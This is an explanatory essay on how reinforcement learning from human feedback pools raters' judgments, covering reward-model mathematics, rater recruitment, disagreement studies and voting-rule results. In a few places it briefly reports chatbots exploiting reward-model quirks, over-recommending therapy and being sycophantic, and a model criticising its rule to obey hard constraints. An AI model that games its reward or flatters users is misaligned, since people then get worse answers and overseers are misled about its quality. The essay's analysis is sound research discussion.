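# Do pooled human ratings teach AI enlightened values or majority bias?

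## How AI systems are trained on human approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that continue a text with the words most likely to follow. A model learns to do this in a stage called pre-training, from a very large body of writing that includes insults, errors and bad advice. Developers therefore train the model further, using people's judgments of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model predicts people will favour. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still describes RLHF as the dominant method of its kind.

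A rater is anyone whose verdicts are used in this training, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user. Each verdict is an approval rating, which can be a thumbs-up, a score on a scale, or a choice between two answers. To train one chatbot on many people's ratings, the developer has to combine them into a single score, a step known as pooling. Raters disagree, sometimes on moral questions, so it is not obvious what the single score represents.

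### One rating, from prompt to trained model

In a hypothetical case, a user writes that her brother has told their parents he is gay, and that the parents have since stopped inviting him to Sunday dinner. She asks whether she should say something. The model produces two answers. Answer A advises her to raise it with her parents, since the exclusion is probably hurting him. Answer B advises her to leave the guest list to her parents and see her brother on other days. A rater reads both and picks B.

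Developers collect these ratings in different ways. OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking nine answers without ties yields 36 pairs. Anthropic had raters chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen reply, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

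The choice then goes to the reward model. This is usually a language model altered so that it puts out a number instead of text: given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score r. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is the logistic function of a's score minus b's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

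Suppose that, early in training, the reward model gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.4. The formula then gives a 38% chance that a rater will choose B. The rater did choose B, so the error, usually measured as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, is 0.97. Training reduces that error by raising B's score and lowering A's. The size of the change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, here 0.62. If the model had already given B a 95% chance, that probability would have been only 0.05 and the change much smaller. Each comparison has little effect, but over very many comparisons the scores adjust until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as they can. If 73 of every 100 raters choose B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1. The prediction depends only on this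 gap, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100.

At OpenAI, most comparisons went to just one rater each because of cost, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. The pooling happens inside the reward model, which generalises from thousands of these single verdicts on different prompts, and a rater who would have disagreed with a verdict may never see that prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, although under ideal conditions it also works as a voting rule, the Borda count.

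In the last stage the chatbot writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person has to read these answers. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, with no human labels on any of them. The developer also subtracts a penalty:

training reward = r(answer) − β × (drift from the starting model)

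Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from their values before this stage. The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes drift.

The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their ratings in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained chatbots against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the chatbot had begun to exploit the first model's quirks. Earlier in the project, the team had seen what such over-training could look like in conversation, when many of its models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed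 any displeasure.

The weight of the penalty, β, also affects what happens to a minority view. A formula in Halpern and colleagues implies that, if training reached its optimum, the odds of B over A in the finished model would equal the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer and the gap is 1, the finished model gives B 73% of the time with β at 1. With β at 0.2, it gives B more than 99% of the time, so an answer that 27 raters in 100 reject becomes the one that nearly every user receives. OpenAI set the weight at 0.02 and Anthropic at 0.001, which was so small that Anthropic's team thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Real training does not reach the optimum, so these weights do not translate directly into percentages, but weights this small give a minority view little protection.

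### Why developers turned to ratings

The method is appealing because people can often recognise good behaviour even when they cannot define it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to express "a well-scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensors. A simple stand-in formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the cook wanted. Demonstration does not always help, since a person cannot easily show a machine with many joints and a non-human body how to move.

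So the team asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors read a task description of a sentence or two, then chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which the team saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

Good conduct in conversation seems to be a similar problem, since there is no complete set of rules for tact or for when to refuse a request, yet most people notice a tactless reply at once. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Paul Christiano gives a similar reason in his retrospective *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to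 evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, rather than to try to specify human utility formally. The first reason he gives why simple versions of this might fail is that evaluating consequences is hard.

The argument works best for backflips, because anyone can tell a backflip from a fall. It is weaker for Sunday dinner, where two raters may each be certain they recognise good conduct and still choose different answers. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and even that figure comes mostly from ordinary writing tasks. Only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgement, according to the project's own annotations. A reward model's score on a moral question may therefore reflect generalisation from ratings of stories and summaries more than anyone's considered view of the question.

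### Who rates, and on whose instructions

The two 2022 papers describe the raters in unusual detail. Both cover models that OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced, so they are not a guide to who the companies use as raters now.

OpenAI's paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Candidates first took a test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves and looked for candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each of those two tasks. Those hired received detailed instructions and could ask the researchers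 questions in a shared chat room.

When raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. A rater who followed the instructions could therefore have given opposite verdicts on the same pair of responses at the two stages.

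Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the preferences of their raters, of the researchers themselves, who wrote the instructions, and of the customers who supplied most of the prompts. They don't claim that any of these groups is the right source. Of the nineteen raters who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. One experiment suggests that the scores did not merely reflect individual quirks. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the raters predicted those of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. But the remaining fifth had passed the same screening test, so the result shows that the scores carry over to similar people and reveals little about anyone else.

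Anthropic took a looser approach. It mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because its stated aim was to test training techniques, not to define those words. It recruited most raters from experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and others through Upwork. The team spot-checked the raters' writing rather than their choices, guessing that people who held interesting conversations would also judge replies well. When Bai and colleagues later compared the raters' choices with their own, the two agreed only about 63% of the time.

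The team hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of filtering. But early on, some 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. In the wider group of 115, about 82% were white.

Anthropic also gave its raters some guidance. It told them that "lying isn't helpful", that the assistant should be polite and friendly, and that it should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour. It also discussed hard cases with its regular workers on Slack. Even so, raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The two companies therefore differed only in degree. OpenAI selected raters for agreement with its researchers and Anthropic did not, but both supplied some of the values that the ratings expressed. How much that matters depends on which of the three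 roles Coyne distinguishes a rater is meant to fill: extending the designers' judgement, supplying independent evidence or exercising authority.

### Ratings beside principles and AI feedback

Human ratings were soon no longer the only source of approval. *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, kept human ratings for helpfulness but used an AI model, guided by a short list of written principles, to judge harmlessness. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Similarly, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 itself to check whether GPT-4's outputs broke a set of human-written rules.

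Neither change removes human approval from the process. The models that Anthropic set out to make harmless had already gone through RLHF on human ratings of helpfulness. People also write the principles, and Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is a product of pooling too, and that somebody must still decide what happens when two principles conflict.

Public information about Anthropic's recent models only partly shows the current mix of human and AI feedback. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that post-training (all the training that follows pre-training) for that November 2025 model included both RLHF and RLAIF, but this is a second-hand summary and gives no proportions. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic describes the goal of post-training as an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement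 of how the model should behave. That description doesn't specify whether people or models judged the answers. Anthropic still uses the constitution, and reports in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that this model was the first to criticise the constitution's rule that it must obey hard constraints even where it considers them unethical.

On this evidence, Anthropic was still using human ratings in late 2025, alongside principles and AI feedback. The evidence does not show what share of the training signal came from people, how many raters there were, or what instructions they followed. An account of GPT-4 cannot establish how OpenAI trains its models in 2026. Reward models have been even harder to examine. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that finished chatbots were heavily scrutinised, while developers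 had seldom released or rigorously evaluated the reward models behind them. Outsiders who want to know what a pooled score favours have usually had to infer it from the chatbot's behaviour, which also reflects pre-training and written rules.

### What the score might stand for

Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose answer B, and the reward model accurately learns the corresponding score gap of 1. At least three explanations are consistent with this result.

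The raters may have chosen B because they think a gay son embarrasses his family. If so, the score contains majority bias, which is unfairness in the learned values that comes from a prejudice most raters share. Calling their preference regressive means judging it morally worse than an available alternative, in this case by the standard of equal regard for gay and straight children. A rater who rejects that standard will also reject the label.

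They may instead have applied a mainstream norm, meaning a standard of conduct that most members of a stated population accept and expect of one another. In many families, grown children do not tell their parents whom to invite, and a rater could pick B for that reason alone, whatever the cause of the quarrel. The population has to be stated because a norm common among young graduates in Manila and Dhaka may not hold among Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, or among the people who eventually use the chatbot.

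Or the choice may match enlightened values, the values people would hold if they were better informed, more reflective and more impartial. Raters who had heard from the brother, knew how such confrontations tend to end, and had thought about it for a few days might still prefer B, perhaps because he had asked his sister to stay out of it, or they might just as easily have switched to A. The rating records only that the rater chose B, whatever the reason.

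## What a rating records and what it leaves out

A rater who picks answer B over answer A also knows how strongly she feels, why she chose B, what she disliked about it, whether A would also have been acceptable, and what in her life shaped her view. None of this reaches the reward model unless the developer asks raters for it.

### What a single verdict drops

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a class party can serve only pork sausages, since most of the families like them. Answer A suggests a dish that every child can eat, and answer B tells her to go with the majority. Seven of ten raters mildly prefer B because it is simpler. The other three prefer A because their children would otherwise have nothing to eat at the party. Each rater gives one verdict, so B wins seven to three.

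The count records which answer a rater prefers but omits intensity, meaning how much the answer matters to the rater. Even when Bai and colleagues recorded intensity, they barely used it. A scale from 1 to 5 only partly solves the problem. People use scales differently, so one rater's 5 may express no more concern than another's 4. Most scales also measure what raters think of the answer, not how much they care about it, and a person can agree strongly that a reply is rude without caring much.

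Raters' reasons matter because they determine how a judgment extends to new cases. A user might ask whether to report a colleague for claiming sick pay while working a second job. Two raters both prefer the answer that advises her to talk to him first, one because the evidence is thin and the other because he thinks nobody should inform on a colleague. If the next user has photographs and a payslip, the first rater would advise a report and the second still would not. Their earlier choices look identical in the data, so the reward model has to extend them to the new case using whatever patterns it finds in other ratings.

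Qualities can also conflict within one answer. A man asks whether calling an ambulance an hour earlier would have saved his father. One reply is consoling but false, and the other is accurate but clinical. The rater has to weigh kindness against truth to choose between them, and the data record only which reply she picked.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to infer trade-offs of this kind from overall marks. One group of online workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group gave the same texts an overall mark from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the mark. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and distortions of material the user had supplied lowered it much less. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so we can learn little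 about moral advice from the exact weights. But the overall marks did contain a weighting of qualities that nobody had decided was right.

A rating also leaves out the rater's background. Suppose a woman asks whether it is wrong to move her mother, who has dementia, into a care home. One rater nursed a parent for six years, another grew up where people regard such a move as abandonment, and a third is 24 and has never thought about it. A developer may have good reasons to count their ratings equally, but without a record of their backgrounds, the developer cannot find out whether experience affects how people rate.

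### Testing the losses on questions about gender

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these losses. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI answers. They scored every answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

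All the prompts concerned gender. The team drew them from collections that researchers use to expose harmful or biased behaviour, and generated the answers with a small model that had no safety filtering. For some answers, they told the model to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The material was therefore much more provocative than ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

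Raters disagreed on 85.3% of items, but the definition of disagreement was strict. About three people rated each answer, and one "agree" beside two "strongly agrees" counted as disagreement. Three people picking at random from five options would disagree 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is more informative. It is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the demographic groups the team examined. The raters were clearly responding to something in the answers, but they were far from full agreement.

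Many participants saw good and bad in the same answer. Among answers that participants rated as emotionally aware, 20.8% also received a toxic rating and 33.5% a rating of stereotypical bias. One prompt asked, in crude language, for an opinion of a man who had killed a little girl, and the model replied with a list of tortures it said he deserved. A rater could sensibly find that this reply recognised the user's anger and was also vicious. If she could give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, she would have to leave out one of those judgements.

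Ratings also varied with the rater's background. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. A gap in odds can sound larger than it is. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving the higher toxicity rating, a man has about a 45% chance. Ratings from people living in Germany and the United States did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the five qualities.

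Ali and colleagues then tested whether the form of the ratings affects the trained model. They trained seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the toxicity ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the resulting answers from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time on average.

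| Version of the ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's verdict for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

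The five-point version reduced toxicity by about 22% more than the two-point version. The team made the two-point version by converting the five-point ratings after they were collected and dropping the neutral ones, which also left less data. The result shows that discarding detail makes the reduction in toxicity smaller, but not how people would have rated if the only options had been yes and no, since some of those who chose "neutral" would have had to choose one.

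Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking a majority vote, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion. Averaging three ratings into one number erases the record of who disagreed, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting also works poorly with three raters and a five-point scale, because all three can choose different points. The team broke such ties at random, which may be why voting did little better than using one rater's verdict. The experiment is good evidence for letting every rater's verdict influence the result, but weaker evidence for preserving disagreement.

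Lower toxicity may not mean better values. The study defined toxic language as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks, especially on cultural, racial or gender groups. Suppose a man asks whether his wife should give up her job because he earns more. A courteous reply that wives do best to follow their husbands' lead might score lower for toxicity than an angry defence of her right to decide. If women and men deserve equal regard, the courteous reply expresses worse values. A model could also lower its score by refusing to discuss the subject. The experiments compare ways of reaching a target that the researchers set, so they cannot establish that a model which reaches it holds better moral views.

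### When more than one answer is acceptable

Some Malaysians will say their country became independent in 1957, and others will say 1963. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Someone from Kuala Lumpur may think of 1957, and someone from Sabah may think of 1963. If most raters choose 1957 and training rewards only the most popular answer, the system will treat 1963 the same as a wrong date.

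*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate the problem; it is not one of the study's results. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language, work and government. Each prompt had three answers, each from a different language model. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not acceptable and gave a short written reason. They could accept all three answers, or none.

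On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. Choosing a single winner would have discarded the other accepted answers. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three raters accepted an answer that gave practical advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. In 70% of cases, an individual rater accepted at least two of the three answers.

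Choosing a winner for each prompt also exaggerated the differences between answer positions. The answer in position A came top on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, yet a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Part of A's lead may come from ties, because 44 prompts had no unique winner and an arbitrary rule was used to break the tie.

The 79% figure is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at that rate independently and regardless of content, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. A stricter test gives a similar result. All three raters accepted two or more answers on 21.5% of prompts, against roughly 18% expected by chance. The instructions may also have made participants more generous by stating that there was no single correct answer and that the researchers expected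 disagreement. The team had asked the models to agree, disagree and take a balanced view, but on sensitive subjects the answers sometimes took the same cautious position. A participant who accepted two answers may therefore not have accepted two points of view.

The written reasons, of which the paper prints a few examples, are better evidence for distinct views. Chua and colleagues describe the study as a diagnostic exercise and do not claim that their 20 participants, 15 of them women, represent Malaysian opinion. The study illustrates well that a forced choice always produces a winner, even when the rater would have been happy with either answer, so a clear result may reflect the question format more than the raters' views.

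Ordinary RLHF can preserve more than the winning answer, since a good second answer can score almost as highly as the first. The second answer is more likely to be lost later, when a weak drift penalty lets the model give the top answer almost every time. Sometimes the developer can avoid this loss by rewarding an answer that covers both views, such as one that explains both 1957 and 1963. It is harder to combine "report your colleague" with "do not report him", because the user can only do one of them.

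### What raters reward without noticing

A rating can also reflect influences the rater didn't intend. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Online workers then marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The workers missed more factual errors when the answers sounded assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers reported more.

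Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher marks for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may come across as more confident. The error counts are more worrying, because the researchers had their own check to compare them with. If the same tendency extends to moral advice, "you owe your brother nothing" will have an advantage over "it depends on what he has asked of you", regardless of which is better advice. That is a guess, since Hosking and colleagues did not test moral advice.

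*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the newest large study of style, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It estimated the effect of each feature of style while holding constant the other measured features and the identity of the models. Answers tended to win more often when they had more bold text, were longer or used more varied vocabulary. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched but differ by a typical amount (one standard deviation) in bold text, the one with more wins about 53% of the time instead of 50%. For varied vocabulary the figure is about 54%.

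A few percentage points can matter a great deal when a training process learns from thousands of votes. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models in the French ranking by ten places or more, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability. Longer answers may win because they are more complete, and sensible use of bold text makes an answer easier to follow. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller comparison of models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, and people seemed to want complete and detailed ones.

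So style is partly a bias and partly a real merit, and votes alone cannot separate the two. *compar:IA* (2026), an earlier account of the French website, attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgement rather than mistakes in recording votes. It also concedes that some users may not read both answers carefully. A later section discusses the related problem of sycophancy, in which an answer appeals to people because it tells them what they like to hear.

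Reward models can add distortions that don't come from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and four reward models chose between paired answers that differed in a deliberately altered feature. The models' preferences differed systematically from people's. The gap was smallest for structured formatting, at about 15%. A chatbot may therefore acquire a habit that goes well beyond anything its raters wanted.

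### Noise and real disagreement

Defenders of simple ratings can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that raters get tired, misread answers and press the wrong button. If disagreement comes mostly from such mistakes, asking many people a quick question will cancel it out, and long questionnaires will waste money and may add confusion.

The best recent evidence for the reply comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write drafts at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers evaluated the drafts both by choosing the better of two and by scoring them against a detailed checklist. Rankings based on the choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the checklist scores, and the choices took less than half the time. A single choice matched the intended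 order only about 67% of the time, so much of the success came from combining the roughly 51 choices per task.

This suggests that a more detailed form doesn't always yield better data. It is compatible with the finding that five points work better than two, because the lawyers were comparing two drafts while Ali's participants were rating answers one at a time. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, points out that people who see a text on its own may overrate it because they don't think of better alternatives. Comparing two texts gives them an alternative to consider, which a thumbs-up rating does not.

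However, the legal drafts had an intended order for the lawyers to recover, and nobody has established one for the question about Sunday dinner. Yang and colleagues also warn that raters can agree closely because they all respond to the same surface features. Consistent data are valuable when the question has a right answer and raters are identifying it. On a contested moral question, consistency might mean only that the question didn't let raters express a second view.

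The most direct way to separate noise from real disagreement is to ask the same people again. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters choose B. They might all have the same weak leaning, with each having a 73% chance of choosing B on any given day. If the developer repeats the question a few weeks later, about 61 of them will give the same answer. Alternatively, 73 might firmly favour B and 27 firmly favour A, in which case all 100 will repeat their choice. The reward model learns the same score gap of 1 in both cases. Extra raters would make the shared leaning easier to detect in the first case, but in the second they would only measure the split more precisely.

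Developers who ask only once cannot tell these cases apart, and neither can Ali and colleagues, whose experiment had no repeat ratings. A repeat rating needs to come late enough that people have forgotten their first answer, but before they have had reason to change their minds.

A second test is whether the disagreement follows a pattern. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, on privileges for the Bumiputera, a category covering Malays and other indigenous peoples. Among young Malaysians, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment across race and religion. But 73% of young Malays supported the privileges, while 65% of young East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. The near-even overall split could look random, but random error would not produce these differences by ethnicity and region.

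In the gender study, differences between groups were real, but agreement within each group was still low, so group membership explains only part of the disagreement. Some of the rest may be carelessness, although the team had already excluded about a quarter of its recruits for failing attention checks, answering too fast or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. Some may be personal conviction that does not follow demographic lines. Written reasons would help distinguish the two, because a rater who can explain her verdict and applies the same reason to the next case is probably not guessing.

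Low agreement can also mean that a question is hard. Hosking and colleagues found very high agreement on whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and much lower agreement on whether it contained factual errors (0.64). Whether an answer contains an error is a matter of fact, but errors take effort to check and some raters will miss them. Preserving that disagreement as a set of equally valid perspectives would be a mistake.

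A stable verdict doesn't always express a value. A rater who reliably trusts a confident tone will give the same answer every time and so pass the repeat test. A developer can detect this by showing different raters the same advice in two styles. If approval changes with the style, the ratings partly reflect presentation.

Ali and colleagues cite Kraus and Kroll's 2025 proposal to preserve disagreement on matters of personal value rather than pool it away. This is a reasonable starting point, but moral questions often contain factual ones. Two raters may disagree about what the sister should do because they value family peace differently, or because one wrongly believes that parents never change their minds. These disagreements call for different treatment, but a developer who sees only a choice between A and B can't tell which kind it is.

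Finding out need not take much extra work if moral questions are as small a share of the prompts as they were at OpenAI in 2022. A developer could keep quick comparisons for everything else. For the moral questions, it could repeat some, ask raters for a sentence of explanation and let them accept both answers.

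## How pooled ratings treat majorities and minorities

Pooling gives the majority what it wants when there are only two candidate answers, because the answer more raters prefer gets the higher score. But when there are three or more, the answer that most raters put first can lose.

### When a compromise beats the favourite

Suppose a couple asks a chatbot whether to serve alcohol at their wedding, since many of their relatives object to drinking. Answer A recommends an open bar in the main hall, B a bar in a side room, and C no alcohol. Sixty percent of the raters rank A first, B second and C third. The other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

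| Answer | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open bar | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 2 |
| B, side room | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1 |
| C, no alcohol | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but B has the highest Borda score, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to another candidate. B loses to A by a modest margin and beats C unanimously.

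Standard reward learning also ranks B first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under ideal conditions a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Zermelo, whose work predates AI, and give a short proof.

During training, a small rise in an answer's score reduces the prediction error if the model has been predicting too few wins for that answer, averaged over its opponents, and increases the error if it has been predicting too many. At the best fit, therefore, each answer's average predicted share of wins equals its actual share:

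Borda score of y = average over all candidates z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and it is the same function for every answer if comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward score.

In the wedding case, the best-fitting scores place B about 0.31 above A and A about 1.24 above C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose B, the side room, over A, the open bar, but only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% would choose B over C, but all of them do. The two predictions average 70%, which is B's Borda score. No set of single scores can reproduce all three pairwise results, so training matches each answer's average but not the individual results.

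The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true split of opinion on every pair of candidate answers, that the reward model can give each answer any score independently of the rest, and that both answers in each comparison come from the same pool. Real developers see only a small sample of comparisons, and their reward models must generalize from one prompt to another. The Borda result therefore describes what the standard method would do with perfect data and does not predict the score of any particular answer.

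It also makes the winner depend on which candidates are included. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40, even though no rater puts C first. Near-duplicates can also change the winner. If the model writes three more versions of B that differ only in wording, and raters split evenly between the versions, each version's Borda score falls to 0.58 and A wins with 0.6. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, so the winner can depend on how often the model repeated itself as well as on what raters wanted.

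If a majority is large enough, its first choice always wins. With three equally common candidates, an answer that more than two thirds of raters put first must have the highest Borda score, because no rival can gain enough points by beating the third candidate. With ten candidates, the threshold is 90%. Below the threshold, an answer that many people find acceptable can beat one that a majority loves and a minority hates. That seems a good result in the wedding example. On other questions, Borda's rule may favour a bland reply that nobody objects to or finds useful, which is a long-standing criticism of it.

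### Majority votes before training

Some developers collect several verdicts on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, although it looks like data cleaning. In the wedding case, the data would now record that A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, but not the margins. A reward model fitted to these labels ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called Copeland's rule. The open bar (A) now comes first, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

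Copeland's rule ranks an answer first if it would beat every other answer in a majority vote. Voting theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner, and Borda's rule does not always rank it first. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to explain why RLHF works well in practice when it appears to fail this basic test. They argue that developers usually collect only one verdict per comparison. Every recorded split is then 100 to 0, as it would be if only the majority's choice were recorded, so ordinary RLHF and Copeland's rule give the same ranking. They prove that, under this condition, RLHF ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the data contain one.

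The proof is sound, but each "majority" in it is a single person. Suppose a different rater, picked at random, judges each of the three pairs of wedding answers. Most raters would choose A over either of the other answers, but A wins both of its contests only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B wins both of its contests 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three answers get equal scores.

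A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If it treats a thousand questions about alcohol at weddings as alike, the single verdicts on them will average out to about 60 to 40, and the Borda result applies again. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", since it comes from the cost of labelling. They recommend that developers who can afford several verdicts per pair take the majority vote deliberately. RLHF would then follow majorities more closely, but it would put first an answer that 40% of raters like least.

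### When a small gain outvotes a large loss

The standard method protects a minority in the wedding case, but it can also fail one badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American teenagers apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather the chatbot used the space for something else.

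Let 80% of users be well off, and suppose for illustration that each gains 0.1 units of welfare when the chatbot leaves the information out. The other 20% each lose 1.0, because they may never learn how they could afford to study. Omission wins the vote by 80 to 20. Its effect on average welfare is:

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.12

With only two candidates, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule and a simple majority vote all choose omission. Omission lowers average welfare whenever a low-income student loses more than four times what a well-off student gains.

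The ratings record which answer each rater prefers, but not how strongly. If each low-income student lost only 0.2, omission would raise average welfare by 0.04 and be the right choice by that standard, yet the raters would make exactly the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons, even an unlimited number of them, can always identify which answer gives the higher average welfare.

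Having more candidate answers helps a little. An answer's Borda score equals its average percentile in the raters' own rankings, so a student can lower an answer's score by ranking many others above it. But she can't rank it lower than last, no matter how much it harms her.

The same paper shows that reward learning avoids this failure and ranks answers by average welfare if the unrecorded differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind on every answer. This condition is plausible when raters disagree because they are tired or careless, but it does not hold in the Pell Grant case, where the disagreement follows family income and one side has far more at stake.

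Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving intense preferences more weight has its own dangers. A few people with extreme views could outweigh everyone else, and anyone who knew that strong feelings counted for more would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

### Averaging people's values

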